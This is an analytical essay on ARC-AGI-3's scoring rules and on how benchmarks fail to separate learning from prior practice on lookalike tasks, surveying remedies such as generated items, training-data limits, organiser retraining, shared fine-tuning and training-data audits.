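The last column adds up to 1.6875. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 11.25%, although the agent cleared 60% of the levels. The cap is 6 ÷ 15, or 40%, so it doesn't affect this score. It would lower the score of an agent that finished each of the first three levels in five moves, because its weighted average would otherwise exceed 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games. The real public games have six to ten levels, but the calculation is the same.

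To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many moves as the human baseline on a level. The lowest possible score for a cleared level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%. The foundation gives the example of an agent that takes 100 moves against a baseline of 10 and earns 1%, but this could not happen on its official leaderboard.

The rules were harsher at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a baseline set by the second-best of ten players and a cap of 100% on each level's score. ARC Prize changed both after looking at nearly a million scorecards from the public games. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the best result out of reach, and a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. The new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point.

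The new limit contains a small puzzle. Both the report and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* put the maximum for a level at 115%. But the printed formula applies the limit of 1.15 first and squares afterwards, which allows 132.25%. To match the text, one would have to square first:

min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

Since a game's score is capped at 100%, the difference only affects how far fast levels can make up for slow ones. Suppose an agent earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game. It can still score 100% for the game if it takes up to about 68% more moves than the human baseline on the last level under the printed formula, but only about 20% more under the version in the text. This gap would hardly have mattered in March, when the best models scored below 1%, but it can matter now that several are close to 100%.

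### Practice also lowers the count

The number of moves measures learning during the test only if the player arrives without preparation. In ARC Prize's preview, persistent players repeated the same games until they reached the smallest possible number of moves, so the foundation counts only a person's first run. But a model may have completed a million runs of similar games before its first run of a hidden one.

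A practised model may then need fewer moves than one that learns as fast as people do, but the cap on game scores hides the difference. If the human baseline is 20 moves on every level, a model that takes 20 moves on each and a practised model that takes 12 both score 100% for the game.

ARC Prize has data that could help distinguish between them. For its games, it estimates the minimum number of moves that a player who already understood the game would need, and it records the best first run by a person on each level. The difference is roughly the number of moves a very good human player uses to explore. If an agent regularly beats the best human and comes close to the minimum, it has hardly explored. It might have worked out the rules from the screen, or it might have already known them. A sceptic would learn more from a chart comparing agents' moves with this minimum than from another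 score of 99%.

Developers also know a great deal about the hidden games without having seen any of them. They know that each one:

- uses the same grid, colours and small set of actions as the public games
- starts with an easy level that introduces the controls
- relies on objects, simple geometry, basic physics and characters with goals
- has several mechanics, which later levels combine
- can be won by a person in about 20 minutes but hardly ever by random play.

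This is close to a specification for lookalike games. ARC Prize has also released its game engine as open-source software, and its documentation includes a guide to building new games in the format. The engine runs at more than 2,000 frames per second on a developer's own computer, so a single copy can run more than 170 million frames a day.

The foundation had a decent reason for this. After the preview, many entrants asked for a way to run games locally so that they could train at scale, and a contest for open research would be pointless if nobody could build anything for it. But the hidden games differ from the public ones only in their mechanics and goals, so whatever a model learns about the format helps with all 110 hidden games.

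### How different is different enough?

ARC Prize says that the public and hidden mechanics overlap little, but it has not quantified the overlap, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

The gap between public and hidden scores doesn't reliably show how different the two sets of games are, because the hidden games may just be harder or easier. A classifier trained to tell public games from hidden ones might succeed only because their colours differ. In Barrett and colleagues' picture puzzles, a network's accuracy fell almost to chance when only the sizes and shades changed and the rules stayed the same. So a hidden set can be very different from the training data in ways that have nothing to do with discovering new rules.

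ARC Prize could turn the novelty check into a better measure. For each hidden game, it could find the public game whose solver shares the most code with the hidden game's solver, then calculate the fraction shared. In the example with two 200-line solvers, that would be 160 ÷ 200, or 80%. ARC Prize could publish the average for the whole hidden set without giving away any game. But the result would depend on who wrote the solvers and in what language. The solvers for two maze games may share fifty lines of code in one language, but only one line in a language with a built-in command for finding a path.

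The hidden games need to differ from whatever the model trained on, and only the developer knows what that was. Even a perfect measure of their distance from the public games can't establish this. Games that are nothing like the 25 public ones may be quite ordinary among 100,000 generated ones.

ARC Prize can't make the hidden games much stranger, because people have to be able to play them. It tested 414 candidate games and kept 135, some of which are already difficult. Only 2 of 14 people finished bp35, and in ARC Prize's published data on the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) nevertheless gives the human score as 100%. That score means each game was beaten by at least one person, so it is a poor guide to how an average person would do.

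The human baseline has a related problem, because it includes only the people who cleared the level. On the hardest levels, the agent is therefore compared with a rather good player. If two out of ten people clear the last level, for example, the baseline is the slower of those two.

Restricting the games to Core Knowledge keeps them fair to people who have never played a video game, but it also narrows the range of ideas that a developer's generator has to cover.

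### Fresh questions from a fixed generator

An evaluator can instead keep the same kind of task and generate new versions for each test. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics questions from GSM8K into templates. A program fills in new names and numbers and works out the answer, so "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5" can become "Omar has 31 apples and gives away 17". They made 50 versions of each question. Models of the time tended to score lower on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied from one version to the next although the reasoning required was the same.

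A model can't have memorised the answer to a new question, but it can still have practised questions of the same type. A developer can write similar templates and use them to generate a huge number of training questions.

Zhao and colleagues' 2026 programs cover all 1,000 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2, so an evaluator could test every model on new examples of each task's rule. This would expose a system that had stored the official answers, just as Moffitt's generators exposed contest programs that had. It would be a weak test of learning, since anyone can train a model on those 1,000 rules beforehand.

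Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, also generated new rules. In their benchmark, gg-bench, a language model invents a game and describes it in words, then writes the code for it. Other agents learn the game by playing against themselves, and the model being tested has to beat them. Ordinary language models such as GPT-4o won 7 to 9% of their games, and reasoning models won about a third.

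The supply of rules is much larger here than in a set of templates, and the trained opponents provide a standard of play without human testers. But the model under test is given a description of the game, so it has to play well without having to work out what winning means, which is most of the difficulty in ARC-AGI-3. The games also come from a language model, so a developer with a similar model and prompt can produce practice games from nearly the same distribution.

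Keeping the generator secret helps for a while, but testing with fresh items reveals more of the generator than reusing a fixed hidden set. Suppose a secret generator has 100 equally likely rules and an evaluator sends 120 new items to a company's model for each test. The company will have seen examples of about 70% of the rules after one test and 97% after three. With a fixed set of 120 items, the second and third tests would reveal nothing new.

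### Replacing the test

The other option is to replace a benchmark once developers have caught up with it. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, models that did very well on ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1% on it. The harness explains part of the gap, but a great advantage of a new format is that hardly anyone has practised it.

The advantage is temporary, and ARC Prize gave up part of it by previewing the format eight months before the launch. Judging by the launch scores, the preview seems to have done little harm. Still, the most informative results for any version probably come from models whose training ended before its format became public.

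Models have also reached high scores on each version sooner than on the one before. About five years after ARC-AGI-1 was released, a preview of o3 scored 87.5% on it. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and by the following spring, according to Push to Talk, the best models were approaching 90%. ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on its semi-private games a little over five months later, in early September.

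Donkers had expected the benchmark to last much longer. He told Push to Talk in the spring that he didn't think a big lab would solve it with money and computing power, and that it would take a system from a completely new paradigm. He presented this as a personal guess.

The top models differ on ARC-AGI-3 mainly in how they store their notes, so their scores are weak evidence of how fast they learn. The benchmark still isn't completely solved. Faisal reports that the best score with the Standard harness is 81.2%, from Claude Fable 5.2, and that GPT-6.2 Astra drops from 100% to 70.3% when it has to use that harness. The $700,000 grand prize for an open-source solution is also unclaimed.

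Replacing a benchmark is also expensive. If each of the 486 people who tested the games for ARC-AGI-3 came for one session, ARC Prize paid them a total of $56,000 to $68,000 before bonuses. Paying the eleven developers must have cost far more. Nobody can compare the new scores with the old ones, because the old scores are percentages of puzzles solved and the new ones are squared ratios of moves.

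ARC Prize still plans to release new versions. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, reported in March that the foundation had started on a fourth version and was planning a fifth, with a release each year for the next two years if progress called for it. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 should arrive in the first quarter of 2027. That would be four to seven months after Astra scored 99.9%, so even with yearly releases, there are long periods when scores on the newest version are already close to the maximum.

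Faisal writes that ARC-AGI-4 will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that can't be solved by applying known ideas. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. ARC Prize said in its September post on Astra that it was considering how to evaluate such innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. It acknowledged that ARC-AGI-3's games are closed-ended, with fixed mechanics and goals.

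None of these accounts describes what a task will look like or how ARC Prize will score it, and scoring may be the hard part. Developers can mass-produce practice tasks for ARC's puzzles and games because a computer can check every answer. If a computer can't judge how good an invention is, developers can't practise this way, but ARC Prize will need another way to score the test.

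## Limiting or equalising the preparation

Developers can train on whatever they like before a new test, however unusual its hidden items are. Some organisers have tried to control the training instead.

### A fixed amount of training data

Omniglot, an early few-shot benchmark, gave everyone the same training set. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum used it in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Systems could learn from a "background set" of 30 alphabets. In the best-known test, a system sees one drawing of each of 20 characters from a new alphabet, then must match another person's drawing to the right one.

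People got this wrong 4.5% of the time. BPL, the researchers' own program, which assembles characters from pen strokes, got 3.3% wrong, and a neural network got 13.5% wrong. With the background set cut to five alphabets, BPL's error rate rose only to about 4%, while the network's rose to about 23%. The network evidently depended much more on training. BPL needed less because its designers had built in knowledge of how people draw. A fixed training set therefore equalises what Chollet calls experience, but not priors.

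The training set did not stay fixed for long. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), a review of three years of progress by the same authors, found that many research groups had changed the task. Some enlarged the background set by rotating its characters and counting each rotated version as a new character. Many also mixed characters from different alphabets in the test, which makes them easier to tell apart. Prototypical networks, a popular few-shot method, had an error rate of about 14% on the original task with the original background set and about 6% with an enlarged one. The rotated characters were in effect lookalike tasks, and nothing in the benchmark stopped people from using them.

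BabyLM, an annual contest to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters, has more detailed rules. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 100 million words for the main track and 10 million for a smaller one. Entrants can use the organisers' collection of children's books, subtitles and recorded speech, or put together their own. They can train on the same text more than once, but the total including repeats can't exceed a billion words in the main track. The organisers added this second limit after the 2024 contest, in which entrants with more computing power tended to do better.

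The rules on text written by other models have loosened. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first contest, generated text didn't count towards the limit if the model that wrote it was trained only on a BabyLM collection. An older FAQ on the BabyLM Challenge website banned pretrained models altogether, including for generating extra data.

In 2026, entrants to the main tracks can use an outside model from an approved list. Text it writes for the entrant's model counts towards the 100 million words, but the text it was trained on does not. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama 3.1 8B among the models approved in 2025. Meta had trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). An entrant could therefore get 100 million carefully chosen words from a model trained on more than 100,000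 times as much text. The organisers forbid entrants only from directly copying the outside model's weights, internal states or word probabilities.

The FAQ in the same document is stricter. It counts the training data of any auxiliary model used to make more data, and it allows more than 100 million words of text only in a "closed system". In such a system, an entrant could train two models on half of the words each, have both write new text, and train a third model on everything. The two passages are consistent only if the approved models are an exception. An example in the FAQ suggests that they are, since entrants may use an approved model to label the parts of speech in a text but may not use an off-the-shelf tagger.

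Generated text counts towards BabyLM's limit on volume, but the text used to train the approved model that generates it doesn't. Entries can therefore benefit indirectly from more text than the limit allows. So far, this loophole hasn't determined who wins. The best 2025 entry that learned from a teacher model averaged 37.6 across the tests, while the organisers' best baseline, trained on ordinary text, averaged 43.5. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that using teacher models doesn't yet work as well as training on natural language alone.

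Generated text may become more useful, though. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes an entry to that year's multilingual track that used a language model to summarise and translate its training text. The entry beat the baseline by 11 points, although some of the gain came from a larger network and from reading text letter by letter. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) finds that generated conversations have realistic vocabulary but lack the broken-off, messy sentences of real speech. It also reports that a small model came much closer to real speech after some training on real dialogues.

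A limit like BabyLM's would need changes to suit a few-shot benchmark. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test models by putting examples in the prompt, but found that models trained on so little text can't reliably learn that way. They cite research reporting that the mechanism needed for this appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. BabyLM therefore measures how much a system learns from its whole training set, and its models can barely take a test of three examples and a question.

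For ARC, organisers could instead limit the number of training puzzles, including generated ones, to, say, 1,000. But a developer could generate a million puzzles, find out which 1,000 are best for training, and submit a system trained on only those. BabyLM's organisers welcome this sort of selection because they want to know what text helps a model learn. In ARC, it would mean that the score again partly measured the developer's cleverness. To prevent this, the organisers would have to choose the training puzzles themselves, as Omniglot did, and forbid rotated copies or at least give everyone the same ones.

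### Organisers who do the training

A limit on training data is useful only if someone can enforce it. In two reinforcement learning competitions, the organisers enforced such a limit by asking for the training code and running it themselves.

In the MineRL competition, first held in 2019, systems had to learn to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft. In the final round, the organisers trained each entry from scratch on their own machines. Each system could take up to 8 million steps in the game, train for up to four days on one graphics card, and learn from recordings of people playing. The organisers changed the game's textures for this round, so code that relied on how the public version looked would fail.

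More than 1,000 people registered, but none of their systems found a diamond. A system scored 1,571 points for completing every step up to and including finding a diamond, and 99 for getting as far as making a stone pickaxe. The winning system averaged about 62 points.

Retraining doesn't remove knowledge that people write into the code, such as the order in which to make tools. So in 2020 the organisers scrambled the inventory information and the actions into strings of numbers with no obvious meaning. The winning score fell to about 40, but the entrants were also different, so the scrambling may not be the only reason.

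The 2020 Procgen competition used the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark and added four hidden ones. For each game, an entry could train for up to 8 million steps and two hours on one graphics card. Since test scores on Procgen rise with the number of training levels, one part of the competition also limited training to 200 levels per game. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Sharada Mohanty and colleagues, 2021) describes the platform that trained and tested thousands of submissions this way. The leading entries mostly refined existing algorithms.

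This design handles lookalike training data better than a hidden test does. An entrant can train on a million similar games at home, but submits only the code, not the resulting weights. The code carries over much less of the benefit than the weights would, mainly well-chosen settings and whatever the entrant wrote by hand.

ARC needs an extra safeguard. In MineRL, the organisers supplied the game and could count every step, but an ARC entry could generate its own puzzles while the organisers train it. This wouldn't take much code, since Nguyen and Trinh produced 36,000 tasks with 72 short programs. The organisers would have to either read the code or supply all the training puzzles and forbid any others.

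Small networks could easily take part. Vakde's network trains in an hour and a half on one graphics card, so ARC Prize could retrain hundreds of entries like it. ARC Prize could also find out whether the 35.69% score of the 76-million-parameter network in 2026 resulted from generated puzzles.

Organisers cannot feasibly retrain commercial models. Training one Procgen entry on 20 games takes 40 hours on a graphics card, at two hours per game, so 1,000 entries take 40,000 hours. A large model trained on 20,000 chips for 90 days would take 43 million chip-hours, about 1,000 times as many as all the Procgen entries together. The model's developer would also have to hand over its code and training data, and the organisers would have to remove everything that resembles the test before retraining the model.

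### The same practice for every model

Organisers who can't remove a model's practice can give the same practice to all the other models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers of the Games didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

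*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* uses "training on the test task" for any training that draws on knowledge of what a test will ask for, without using the test items themselves. This includes training on lookalike data. The paper treats such training as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and assumes that nobody can reliably detect or forbid it.

They took 56 base models, meaning language models that haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They tested these on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To separate a model's age from the computing power spent on it, they fitted the equation

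A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, c is the point where models start to beat guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at the same computing power.

The newer models were ahead by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) all 56 models on the same practice questions, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, so the gap practically disappeared.

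To check their method, the researchers deliberately gave some of the older models extra practice. This produced a gap like the one between old and new models, and giving all the models the same practice removed it. They also looked at HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. In the usual format, a model rates how likely each answer is as a continuation of the question, and newer models had almost no advantage. When the same questions listed the answers as options A to D, newer models led by more than 11 points.

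| Comparison | Gap before shared practice | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, newer and older models | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, newer and older models | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, older models with and without extra practice | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K, older models with and without extra practice | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| ARC Challenge as multiple choice, newer and older models | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag as multiple choice, newer and older models | 11.4 | 0.9 |

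The experiment with listed options is good evidence that contamination was not the main cause. A model that had memorised the answers should have been ahead in both formats, so the newer models had probably just learned how to take multiple-choice tests.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the adjustment into a general method. They fine-tuned each of 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then compared how the benchmarks ranked them. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement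 improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

After the shared practice, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70% before. That factor rises with the computing power used in training. Zhang and colleagues measure what they call "model potential", which is how well a model does after preparing for a task. This is useful to a company choosing a model to adapt to its own work.

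### Does this work for a few-shot test?

A few-shot benchmark is meant to measure what a system can do without such preparation. The earlier toy model of coverage, with 1,000 equally likely rules, shows the conflict. Suppose a veteran has practised 3,000 generated tasks and a newcomer has practised none, and both then practise the same additional tasks.

| Shared practice tasks | Newcomer's unpractised share | Veteran's unpractised share | Difference |
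|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 95 points |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2% | 35 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.2% | 5 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% | 0 |

If both systems get a little of the same practice, the one already trained on lookalike data keeps much, perhaps most, of its advantage. Enough practice to remove that advantage also makes nearly every rule in the test familiar, so neither system has to learn much from the examples.

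Shared practice on the format is more promising. All models could train on the same few puzzles, which would teach them how ARC presents its grids and what an answer looks like but cover few of the hidden rules. This would remove the advantage of a model that already knows the format, such as Gemini 3 Deep Think, which knows ARC's colour code, but not the advantage of a model that has practised the rules.

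The training data also has to suit the model. When Nguyen and Trinh trained Qwen3.8-27B to answer ARC puzzles without reasoning, it scored 2.08%, far below its score with reasoning. Comparing models after such training would mostly show which ones the training had damaged.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar sensitivity in mathematics. One model's accuracy on the same test varied by more than 16 points depending on which set of 1,000 practice problems they used. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. Reinforcement learning on that question first teaches the model the format. The model then answers each test question many times, and the training rewards its most common answer without using the correct one.

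On a set of mathematics tests, fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model had reported scores about 27 points higher on average than the original. After Wang and Heckel put all the models through their procedure, the gap nearly vanished, though a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept a lead. The original model had already trained on a large amount of mathematics, so the procedure equalised only the last stage of preparation and couldn't show how the model would have done without that earlier training.

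Using the procedure on ARC's hidden puzzles would change the test, because the system would carry what it learned from one puzzle to the next. Organisers could instead use public puzzles for the shared practice. Wang and Heckel's check suggests this could work, since models that practised on half of a mathematics test did about equally well on the other half.

Shared practice also requires enough training data. Zhang and colleagues used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and recommend that new benchmarks include training data. ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games. ARC Prize could make more for shared practice, but developers would also use them in their own training.

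Closed models are a further obstacle, because some companies don't let customers fine-tune them. Zhang and colleagues say that this is the providers' problem, and that such tests would give providers a reason to allow fine-tuning. But a company whose model already ranks first has little reason to help its competitors catch up. An evaluator could instead put the same practice examples in every model's prompt, which needs no access to the weights. However, a prompt holds far fewer examples than a training set and may not have the same effect as training.

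### Excluding specially prepared systems

ARC Prize excludes prepared systems from its main leaderboard. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the leaderboard should discount gains from both task-specific and domain-specific overfitting "to the extent possible". Ignoring scores on the public games removes the gains from task-specific overfitting. Domain-specific overfitting, through lookalike games or a specialised harness, also raises scores on hidden games, so ARC Prize has to decide which systems to admit.

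ARC Prize based its policy partly on its own test of harnesses. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize also took the result as proof that the model could read the screens and send its moves without trouble.

The test supports a rule against specialised harnesses, which ARC Prize can enforce because it runs the models itself. ARC Prize originally planned to use no harness and now reports results with two general ones. The test doesn't help with lookalike training, because a company does that before ARC Prize gets access to the model.

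Prepared systems can still appear on the community leaderboard, where ARC Prize asks for general-purpose systems but doesn't check most scores. Tycho, a July entry, has a reported score of 100% on the public games, at a cost of $2,986. It has a model write a program of each game's rules and test it, so the score may be some evidence of how well that method works, but it isn't comparable with a score on hidden games.

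ARC Prize's testing policy requires a commercial API on the main leaderboard to bring in more than $10 million a month, to ensure "sufficient commercial generalization pressure against benchmark overfitting". The idea is that revenue is a sign of a general model, because a company with that many paying customers needs a model that is good at more than ARC puzzles.

This rule keeps out a start-up that trains a model only for ARC and sells access to it. It does much less to stop a large company from adding a million ARC-style puzzles to the training data of a general model. The puzzles cost little to make, they are a tiny part of the training data, and customers probably won't notice any difference. ARC Prize believes that leading models from some of the largest companies in the field overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which counts against the rule.

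The threshold also shuts out small laboratories, whose models may be the most interesting for sample efficiency. They can still enter the competition or hope that ARC Prize picks their open-source system for verification. The policy sets no limit on the computing power or money spent on pretraining those systems.

ARC Prize can investigate suspected violations, such as "targeting our evaluation sets". Its board then makes a recommendation, with advice from a panel of three outside academics. The foundation can remove the results, publicly announce the removal, and ban the company from future tests, permanently if necessary.

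A public ban would embarrass a large AI company, so the threat is some deterrent to outright cheating. It is less clear whether the policy covers practice on lookalike puzzles, because a developer who generates them from the public examples hasn't accessed the hidden sets, and the policy doesn't define how much practice makes a system specially prepared. ARC Prize also couldn't easily prove a violation from scores and recordings alone, as the dispute over Claude Opus 5 shows.

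### Checking what a model was trained on

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should report train-test overlap, the extent to which a model has trained on a test's data. Outsiders can't measure it without the training data. They examined the documentation of 30 models and found the necessary information for only nine. The developers of four had released the training data, and those of the other five had published overlap figures and explained how they got them.

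Such reports would help with contamination, but they would reveal training on lookalike data only if they also covered generated tasks. BabyLM already requires something similar. Entrants who use their own data must describe it and provide a download link, and those who use an outside model must submit the text it generated and any data they used to fine-tune it.

Commercial developers won't publish all their data, but they could let an auditor look at a sample. If a company trained on 15 trillion tokens, including a million ARC-style puzzles of 5,000 tokens each, the puzzles would make up one part in 3,000. If the auditor drew 10,000 passages of 5,000 tokens at random, about three of them should be puzzles, and the chance of finding none would be only about 4%. The auditor wouldn't need to know the hidden puzzles, because grids of digits are easy to recognise.

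The auditor would still depend on the company to provide the complete data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, proposes a way to check this. The developer gives a verifier copies of the model saved during training, along with the data and the code. The verifier repeats a few stretches of training and checks that the weights come out nearly the same. It also tests whether each saved copy does unusually well on the data it was supposedly just trained on, since models temporarily fit recent data better. A developer who swaps in a false dataset should fail these checks.

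The method worked against a range of attempted deceptions on small language models. Applying it to a frontier model would be much harder, because repeating even a short stretch of training takes thousands of chips, and the verifier could miss a little undeclared training that falls between the stretches it repeats. The developer would also have to trust the verifier with its data and weights.

Samples of training text would miss much of the practice that matters for ARC-AGI-3, because models practise games through reinforcement learning and produce the training data as they play. An auditor would instead need a list of the games and the number of attempts at each. That list should be far shorter than the training text, so a person could play some of the games and judge how closely they resemble ARC's.
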